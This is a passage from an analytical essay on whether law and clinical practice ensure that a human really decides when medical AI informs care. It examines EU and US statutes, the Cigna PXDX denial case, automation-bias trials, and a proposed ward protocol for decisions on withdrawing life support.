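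The family would still have to show that a proper review would have led to a different outcome. If the hospital proves that any careful doctor would also have withdrawn ventilation, the claim for the patient's death will probably fail, however little thought the doctor gave the decision. Negligence law compensates people for harm, whereas a clause on human determination concerns how the doctor reached the decision. A disciplinary body can act on a bad process even if it made no difference to the patient.

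Under the *Bolam* test, if most doctors come to accept accurate systems' outputs at a glance, a court may regard doing so as responsible practice. Professional statements that require review reduce this risk, because a doctor who skips the review has to explain why she departed from her profession's published standard.

No known judgment or statute relies on the AI texts of UNESCO, WHO or the WMA to settle who should have made a decision about a patient. One may still exist, because many courts do not publish all their decisions and legislators often borrow an idea without naming its source.

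The WMA's Declaration of Helsinki, adopted in 1964 to address medical research, shows what such reliance might look like. In *Abdullahi v. Pfizer* (2009), Nigerian families alleged that Pfizer had tested an antibiotic on their children without informed consent. A federal appeals court in New York allowed the case to proceed, citing the Declaration as part of the evidence that international law prohibits experiments on people without their consent. The court also relied on treaties and on the many countries whose domestic law contained the same rule. Human determination in medicine does not yet have comparable support, as the binding rules on AI show.

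### What binding rules require of the human

Of six binding rules that bear on medical AI, two require only that people be able to oversee a system.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Must a human decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Organisations that process personal data | No significant decision based solely on automated processing | Yes, unless an exception applies |
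| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Makers of high-risk systems, with related duties on users | People can understand, override and stop the system | No |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | States that ratify it | Oversight suited to the context and risks | No |
| Italy's Law 132 of 2025 | Medical practice in Italy | AI supports care, and the decision stays with the doctor | Yes, a medical practitioner |
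| California's SB 1120 | Health plans and insurers | A professional makes any adverse decision on medical necessity | Yes, a physician or other competent licensed professional |
| Illinois's 2025 act on AI therapy | Therapists and anyone offering therapy | AI makes no independent therapeutic decisions | Yes, a licensed professional |

**Article 22 of the GDPR** covers decisions that have legal effects or affect a person in a similarly significant way, which plainly includes stopping her ventilator. It applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but the Court of Justice of the European Union has made that limit harder to use as a way around the article. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, a German credit agency argued that it only produced scores and that the banks made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank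 "draws strongly" on it. A family could argue that a prognostic score is likewise the real decision in a hospital whose doctors nearly always follow it. A court could reject the analogy because a doctor usually has far more information than a loan officer, but records showing that doctors almost never depart from the score would help the family.

The exceptions weaken the article. Automated decisions are lawful if the person explicitly consents, if they are necessary for a contract, or if a national law authorises them with safeguards, but decisions that use health data generally need explicit consent or a substantial public interest. A person who consents still has a right to human intervention, but only after the automated decision. The GDPR also does not protect dead people's data, so the woman's representative would need to invoke it before the withdrawal.

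**Article 14 of the AI Act** instead requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements help a doctor who wants to make her own decision. But a hospital could meet all of them while its doctors approved each recommendation unread, because Article 14 requires only that they be able to exercise oversight.

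Article 14 sets a stricter rule for software that identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. It generally prohibits acting on a match until two competent people have separately verified it. The article has no equivalent rule for a recommendation to withdraw life support. EU law therefore requires more human checking before someone acts on a face match than before a doctor acts on a prognosis, which is hard to justify given the stakes.

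Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 applies from 2 August 2026 to a list of sensitive uses that includes emergency triage of patients, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. On either timetable, the article does not yet bind the maker of a prognostic system sold as a medical device. Whether it already applies to triage software depends on which timetable is in force, so a hospital should check the current consolidated Act. It should also check how the Act now covers medical devices, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving them to a part of the Act where Article 14 would not apply directly.

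**The Council of Europe's convention**, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first treaty on AI and human rights. It requires states to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and risks, along with remedies and procedural safeguards for people whose rights an AI system significantly affects. It does not require a human to make any particular decision. It covers public authorities and those acting for them but lets states choose how to address other private actors, so a private hospital's position would depend on national measures. The convention takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and it binds only those that have ratified. Anyone citing it therefore needs to check whether it is in force and whether their country has joined.

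**Italy's Law 132** comes closest to UNESCO's health paragraph. Under Article 7, AI may support prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the choice of therapy, but the decision is "always" left to those who practise the medical profession. Because the law refers to the medical profession rather than the health professions in general, it appears to mean physicians, as the WMA does. The provision sets no penalty, and a family would probably have to rely on it within a malpractice claim or a disciplinary complaint. It also makes no exception for defibrillators or insulin pumps, so putting "always" into binding law does not solve the problem of treatment that cannot wait.

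**California's SB 1120**, in force since January 2025, bars insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do that, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. This is the rule the stroke patient needs, because it forbids the insurer's software to reject her rehabilitation at all.

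The statute is unusual because it specifies what the professional must consider. A reviewer who signs hundreds of denials an hour cannot plausibly have considered each patient's history, so a regulator can use the insurer's logs as evidence of a violation. The rule restricts only denials, and software may still approve care. This makes sense for insurance, where a wrongful denial usually harms the patient more than a wrongful approval, but not for prescribing, where a wrongful approval can be dangerous.

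Illinois's act, signed in August 2025, bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in mental health care and from communicating with clients as a therapist would. A licensed professional must review and approve any AI-generated treatment plan. The state can impose penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Unlike most clauses on human determination, the act protects people who have no clinician, because it also applies to companies that offer AI therapy directly to the public. However, it exempts self-help materials, so a company might try to avoid it by selling its chatbot as a wellness aid.

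The two American statutes can require a human decision because each covers a narrow set of acts whose number and timing the legislature could foresee. The AI Act and the convention apply to uses as varied as recruitment software and border control, where requiring a person to decide every case would often be unworkable. Italy's law is an exception because it requires a human decision across the whole of medicine, which it can do by leaving the hard cases to the courts.

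### Is soft law empty?

Journalists raised doubts about a non-binding text when UNESCO presented the Recommendation in November 2021. Officials replied that member states realised the world "needs" the agreement and that it was a step in the right direction, according to Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021). Their reply explains why states adopted the Recommendation but gives no reason to expect anyone to comply with it.

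Figures from Europe support the sceptics. On 15 July 2026, WHO's regional director for Europe said in *Govern AI in health before the gaps become irreversible* (Kluge, 2026) that nearly two-thirds of the region's countries were using AI in diagnostics and half had introduced chatbots for patients, while 8% had a health-specific AI strategy. Almost 40% had no ethical guidance on AI in health, several years after UNESCO and WHO had each published a text that ministries could copy.

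These figures are older than the speech. They match those in WHO/Europe's *Is your doctor’s AI safe?* (2025). Of the 50 countries that replied, out of 53 in the region, 32 used AI-assisted diagnostics, four had a health AI strategy and seven were developing one. WHO/Europe's *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems* (2026) dates the survey to 2024–2025, so some countries may have acted since. A country without a strategy may also still have relevant law, since every EU country in the survey already applied the GDPR. But 86% of countries named legal uncertainty as a barrier to adopting AI, which suggests that hospitals could not tell clearly from either the soft texts or the existing statutes what they may do.

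The best evidence on the other side is the OECD's definition of an AI system. The definition, revised in 2023, appears almost word for word in the Council of Europe's convention and in very similar terms in the AI Act, so a non-binding text helped determine what two binding instruments cover. But legislators needed a definition, and this one placed no burden on anyone. They did not adopt the OECD's older phrase about a "capacity for human determination".

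The medical clauses' influence on legislation is harder to show. Italy's "always" resembles UNESCO's, but the idea that only doctors practise medicine is much older than either text. Japan's ministry derived a similar rule from a statute that had nothing to do with AI. In California, the state's medical association sponsored SB 1120 in response to insurers' denials of care, so the influence there seems to have come from organised physicians rather than UN agencies. If so, the profession's statements may matter more for future law than the agencies' statements, because medical associations lobby legislatures and can supply draft legislation.

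So the clauses are useful, even though the sceptics are right about enforcement. A family that sues over the woman's death should base its claim on consent, negligence or data protection, and cite UNESCO or the WMA only to support its account of what a careful hospital does. A ministry can gain more from the non-binding texts, because it can turn their wording into a purchasing condition or a licensing rule within months. Courts may take much longer to use them. The court in New York relied on the Declaration of Helsinki 45 years after its adoption, and hospitals are already using the systems that these clauses address.

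## Checking that a human really decided

A signature shows who approved an order and perhaps when, but not whether that person decided anything. Suppose the chart of the woman on the ventilator contains the line "AI recommendation reviewed, withdrawal approved", with a doctor's name and the time 03:12. The entry would look the same whether the doctor thought for an hour or just clicked once.

Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, note that research on oversight has shown that a human's presence alone is not enough. Overseers tend to rely on a system too much or distrust it too much. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, add that overseers need authority, meaning the independence to question and challenge the system's output.

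### Five conditions for a real decision

| Condition | What the doctor needs | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Long enough to go through the record and talk to the family | Approvals within seconds, or in batches |
| Information | The patient's record, the basis of the forecast and the patient's known wishes | The doctor signed without opening the record |
| Competence | The ability to judge the case without the system | She misses errors planted in test cases, or cannot give a prognosis when the system is down |
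| Authority to refuse | A power to reject the output that takes effect at once | An override rate near zero, or overrides that wait for a manager |
| No penalty for refusing | The same treatment whether she agrees or disagrees | Only doctors who disagree must explain themselves, or scorecards reward speed |

A decision needs all five conditions. For example, a doctor whose refusal can be reversed by a manager has not made the decision, even if she had an hour and the full record.

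The software's logs will usually show whether a doctor lacked time or information. Competence has to be tested, and somebody has to ask whether doctors who disagreed were penalized. None of these signs is conclusive. A doctor who has treated the woman for two weeks and spoken to her daughter that afternoon may need only ten seconds to sign. An override rate near zero may mean that doctors are afraid to refuse, that the system is very accurate, or that the ward has had too few cases for an override to be likely.

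### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how the US insurer Cigna used a system called PXDX. Software compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers the test or procedure necessary. If the diagnosis is not on the list, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signs the denial. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

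According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total, whereas spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, or about 40 hours' work at the average speed. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit fifty denials.

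Former employees said the doctors also saw no patient records. Each month the doctors received a scorecard of how many cases they had cleared, which may have discouraged them from slowing down. Because they were physicians, a clause requiring only that "a licensed physician" make the final decision would have appeared to be met. The former executive who developed the system told ProPublica that reviewing every rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more medical directors. He was right about the staffing, and a hospital that promises a human decision in every case has to work out how many reviewers it needs.

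Appeals did little to correct this. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified. Few patients persist that long, and Cigna expected only 5% to appeal. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that the first decision was sound.

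Cigna called the report "riddled with factual errors". It said that PXDX covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, pays 94% of the claims it checks, and leads to the denial of less than 1% of all claims. According to Cigna, nobody goes without care because the check comes after treatment, and doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. Cigna also said that the software only matches codes and involves no AI, and that medical directors have no incentive to deny claims and do review the ones that don't match. ProPublica replied that its story had described refusals to pay for care, not to provide it.

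Most of this reply concerns how much harm the denials did. Only the last point addresses whether a doctor decided, and Cigna gave no review times of its own. If the software is not AI, the clauses on AI do not apply to it, but a list of codes can displace a doctor's judgement as easily as a neural network can. The case shows how a requirement for a doctor's decision can fail when there are many cases and each seems minor. The stakes were far lower than in intensive care, so we should not infer that doctors withdraw ventilation in the same way.

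Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California. Their insurance policies said that "a Medical Director" would determine medical necessity, and Cigna argued that it had complied because doctors used the algorithm. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge rejected a reading under which an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He allowed the claim for breach of fiduciary duty to proceed and dismissed others. The ruling suggests that a contract's wording about who decides can carry legal weight, but the judge made no finding about what the doctors did, because at that stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. The case was still far from trial in August 2026, when the parties proposed in *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that argument over whether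 it can proceed as a class action run until March 2027.

### Doctors shown wrong advice

Even a doctor who takes her time may be swayed by a wrong output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of each group consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician. The physicians given flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, and their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5%.

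So neither training nor the freedom to ignore the advice was enough to protect them. However, the trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the loss of correct advice in those three cases rather than the influence of wrong advice.

The 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy. Seventy-two trained physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with three planted errors. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic-light colour based on the average rating from three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result is encouraging, but the warning depended on other AI models, and the light would probably be green if all three shared the error.

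The most relevant result comes from a simulation with trainee radiologists, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. The trainees put breast images into standard categories of suspicion and then chose what to do next, sometimes after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the right category despite the wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate. The opposite pattern, a wrong category with the right management, occurred in only 4.3%. A doctor can therefore read the evidence correctly and still follow the software's estimate when choosing what to do. In the ventilator case, a sound prognosis in the doctor's own words would not prove that she herself decided to withdraw ventilation.

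Earlier studies of mammography had found the same weakness. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. Showing doctors an explanation may not solve the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from biased recommendations.

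These experiments used written cases or stored images, and no patient's life depended on the answer. The researchers also made the advice wrong in 30% to 50% of the cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate, to avoid needing many more participants. The results show that a doctor's agreement is weak evidence that an output is right, but not how often a doctor would wrongly end life support. Doctors may be more careful when a patient could die, but a prognosis is harder to check than a mammogram because a doctor can't find the answer by looking at the scan again.

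### Doctors with AI against AI alone

In most trials, doctors have not improved on the AI's answer. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked 101 US generalist physicians to write management plans for cases based on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Each physician handled two cases with conventional resources, two with the model GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved their plans, but the plans still scored below those of leading models working alone.

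Part of the reason, according to the chat transcripts, is that the physicians exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with the model and left out many of its appropriate recommendations. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have been better than both their own plans and the recommendations it gave them. So the physicians knew things the model had missed, but they combined their knowledge with its recommendations badly.

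Wu and colleagues also found that omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in AI recommendations. This is a problem for any rule that relies on review, because a doctor who reads a recommendation line by line may notice a dangerous drug, but nothing on the page will alert her to a missing test. She is more likely to notice the omission if she has already worked out what she would do.

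Other trials fit this pattern. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. The trial did not show that doctors working with AI did better than AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model. Those with access scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

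These trials scored written plans against a marking scheme. Wu and colleagues warn that their cases were outpatient and mostly low-urgency, so they may not represent hospital patients. A decision to withdraw ventilation differs even more from those cases, because experts can agree on the right tests for a persistent cough but not on whether this woman would accept life with a severe disability. Still, the trials undermine the assumption that AI medical advice becomes safer when a doctor reviews it.

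### Losing skill, and reading less

A doctor who can judge a case without the system today may not be able to in a year. In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres began using AI to find growths in other procedures. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after.

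The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload might explain some of the drop. If the drop reflects lost skill, it happened within months and among experienced doctors. Nobody has shown the same for prognosis in intensive care, but skill could be even harder to maintain there, because a doctor who withdraws ventilation never learns whether the patient would have recovered, whereas an endoscopist can learn from a later examination that she missed a growth.

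MASAI, a Swedish trial of mammography screening with about 106,000 women, provides contrary evidence. Two radiologists normally read each Swedish screening mammogram. In the AI group, software scored the images and marked suspicious areas, one radiologist read most of them, and two read only those with the highest scores. This cut the number of readings by 44%. Results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026 showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. Interval cancers are found between screening rounds, often because screening missed something. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that the AI group did not do clearly worse, and it did show this. Screening with AI also detected a larger share of the cancers, 80.5% against 73.8%, without more false alarms.

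MASAI provides better evidence than the written cases because it followed real women for two years, though it did not measure deaths. It shows that a health system can halve some of its human review without making screening less accurate. It does not show that software can screen alone, since radiologists read every image and decided whom to call back. The arrangement would also satisfy the World Medical Association's physician-in-the-loop rule, which calls for review before an output shapes care. A hospital short of doctors can gain more from one careful review than from two routine ones, provided that somebody has tested the arrangement.

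### When review adds errors

Whether review helps depends on three numbers. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *o* the share of correct outputs that she spoils by overriding them. Review removes *ec* errors and adds (1 − *e*)*o*, so the error rate changes by

(1 − *e*)*o* − *ec*.

Take a system that is wrong in 4% of cases. A careful reviewer corrects half of its errors and spoils 1% of its correct outputs, so the change is 0.96 × 1% − 4% × 50%, a fall of 1.04 percentage points. A weaker reviewer corrects 20% and spoils 2%, and errors rise by 1.12 points. In 10,000 cases, the results look like this:

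| | Careful reviewer | Weaker reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors before review | 400 | 400 |
| Errors corrected | 200 | 80 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 96 | 192 |
| Errors after review | 296 | 512 |
| Total overrides | 296 | 272 |

The last row matters to hospital auditors because both reviewers override the system in a little under 3% of cases, yet one prevents about a quarter of the errors and the other increases them by more than a quarter. An override rate near zero can reveal that nobody is deciding, but a healthy-looking rate doesn't show that the decisions are good. Judging the decisions requires finding out which overrides were right.

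The weaker reviewer is realistic. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, when the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers still gave the right rating in about 20% of cases and very experienced readers in about 46%. Spoiled outputs can also be far more common than 2%. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* tested examiners on Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The examiners disregarded a correct suggestion and made the wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases, and reached the right diagnosis despite a wrong suggestion in about 5%. Their error rate was therefore about 11 percentage points higher than if they had accepted every suggestion.

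Better systems make the reviewer's task harder. If the AI is wrong in only 1% of 10,000 cases, the careful reviewer corrects 50 errors but wrongly changes 99 correct outputs. She now adds more errors than she removes, even though she reviews as carefully as before. She might also become less alert as errors become rarer.

The formula counts every error equally, but for the woman on the ventilator some errors are much worse than others. Withdrawing treatment from someone who would have recovered kills her, while continuing for another week usually leaves the choice open. Suppose that all 400 AI errors are mistaken recommendations to withdraw, and that all 192 correct outputs the weaker reviewer wrongly changes lead to needless continuation. Her review then saves 80 patients and causes 192 needless continuations, which is worthwhile if one wrongful death is more than 2.4 times as bad as one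 needless continuation. Most people would put the ratio much higher. A hospital could therefore justify letting one doctor stop a withdrawal but requiring more than one to start it. However, continuing does harm if it means weeks of suffering that the patient had refused in advance.

### Oversight rules as cover for flawed systems

Ben Green, who studies the regulation of government algorithms, drew a harsher conclusion from such evidence in 2022. In passages quoted by Kandikatla and Radeljić, he argues that people cannot do what oversight policies require of them, and that the policies therefore "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms" without fixing the algorithms. He wants institutional oversight to replace human oversight as the main safeguard. Before deploying an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its form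 of human review works.

This could happen in a hospital. A member of the ethics committee points out that nobody has tested the prognostic system on patients with brain injuries. The project manager replies that a doctor will always make the final decision, and the committee approves the purchase. The doctors assume that the committee checked the system, so they mostly agree with the system. Each group relies on the other to catch errors, and when a patient dies the blame falls on whoever signed. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite a warning that the human in such an arrangement can become a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame for a software failure.

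Green wrote about government officials, but doctors' training and the risk of losing their licence are weak grounds for exempting them from his argument, since trained physicians followed wrong advice in the trials described above. His argument, however, concerns whether human review protects against errors. It does not weaken the reasons for human determination that do not depend on catching errors, such as dignity. His proposal is also compatible with a human decision, since a hospital can test its system thoroughly and still leave each decision to a doctor.

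His argument does count against giving a system credit for human review that nobody has measured. Brazil's resolution, for instance, lets an institution grading a system's risk consider how much humans intervene. A hospital should lower a system's risk grade because of human review only if it has estimated how many errors its doctors correct and how many they introduce. The same caution applies to Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires only that people be able to step in.

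### The cost of a human veto

If a system is more accurate than its reviewers, a rule that lets them overrule it will lead to deaths. With the weaker reviewer's numbers, the rule produces 112 extra errors in every 10,000 cases, which would mean 112 deaths if each error were fatal. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a JAMA article of August 2026, argues that in medicine generally, once an AI is consistently more accurate than doctors, asking people to catch its mistakes will probably make the results worse. Two of the article's co-authors have business interests in medical AI.

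Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reviews evidence on how well humans and AI perform together. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical, found that pairing humans with AI improved results where humans alone had been better, but made them significantly worse than the AI's alone where the AI had been better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. One suggested cause is algorithm aversion, a tendency to override algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate, which is strongest among highly trained experts.

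According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, responded by asking whether anyone would want a language model to treat their chest pain in an emergency room. His question appeals to intuition, and a patient who knew the model was more accurate might well say yes. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji makes the stronger objection that better performance on a task does not guarantee better health. In a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care, an AI system improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect how often treatment failed. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) likewise cautions that results from written cases do not establish safety in real care. But this objection is only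 about missing evidence, which trials with real patients could supply within a few years.

The reply from responsibility holds even if the AI is no worse than the doctor. It requires the doctor to have grounds for her decision, so her signature is not enough. If she approves in seconds, she has only the grounds the software gave her. But few people would accept 112 extra deaths so that somebody could be answerable for the other 9,888 cases. For an insulin dose, where mistakes are usually simple errors, the reply carries little weight against a large gain in safety.

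The reply based on patient values is better because it addresses what the system is more accurate about. The JAMA article lists five tasks, from taking a history to managing chronic disease, and for each one clinicians can often say what a good answer would be. A survival forecast can also be right or wrong. Whether to continue ventilation is different, because two patients with the same forecast can reasonably want opposite things. If the daughter says her mother would have wanted another month, and the doctors continue ventilation, they have not made an error that a better model would have avoided.

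But this reply doesn't entitle a doctor to adjust the forecast as well. If a well-tested system puts the chance of recovery at 5% and she feels it is more like 30%, she is overriding the system on a matter of fact, where the evidence doesn't favour her judgement over the system's. She should depart from the forecast only for a reason the system could not have taken into account, such as sedation that masked the patient's responses. The people who can speak for the patient's wishes and answer for the outcome should decide what to do with the forecast. In practice, the forecast and the decision will sometimes be hard to separate, because families ask doctors what they "really think" and Brazil's resolution requires a doctor to make her own prognosis.

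### A protocol for the ward

A hospital that uses a system to inform withdrawal of life support could adopt four rules:

1. **Name the decider.** Before anyone sees the output, the record names the physician who will decide and the person who speaks for the patient. The physician must have time to examine the patient and meet the family, and can reject the output without anyone's permission.

2. **Record an independent view first.** The physician enters her own prognosis and provisional recommendation, and only then does the software show its output. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends keeping three entries: the initial decision, the AI result and the final decision. Doctors can still learn from the system in this order. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians corrected between 35.4% and 47.2%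 of their initially wrong diagnoses after seeing the AI's advice. Working without it first may also help them keep their skill.

3. **Log reasons, whichever way the decision goes.** The physician explains agreement as fully as disagreement, so that refusing the output is never the more laborious choice. The reasons must refer to this patient, including what her representative said about her wishes. "Agree with AI" is not a reason.

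4. **Audit the overrides, and a sample of the agreements.** A second physician judges the case without seeing the output or the first decision. Checking only the overrides would reveal spoiled outputs but miss the errors that doctors accepted. The hospital should set no target for the override rate and should be careful with small numbers. If the true rate is 3%, a ward with 30 cases a year has about a 40% chance of seeing no overrides at all, whereas none in 100 cases would happen only about 5% of the time and would justify asking the doctors why.
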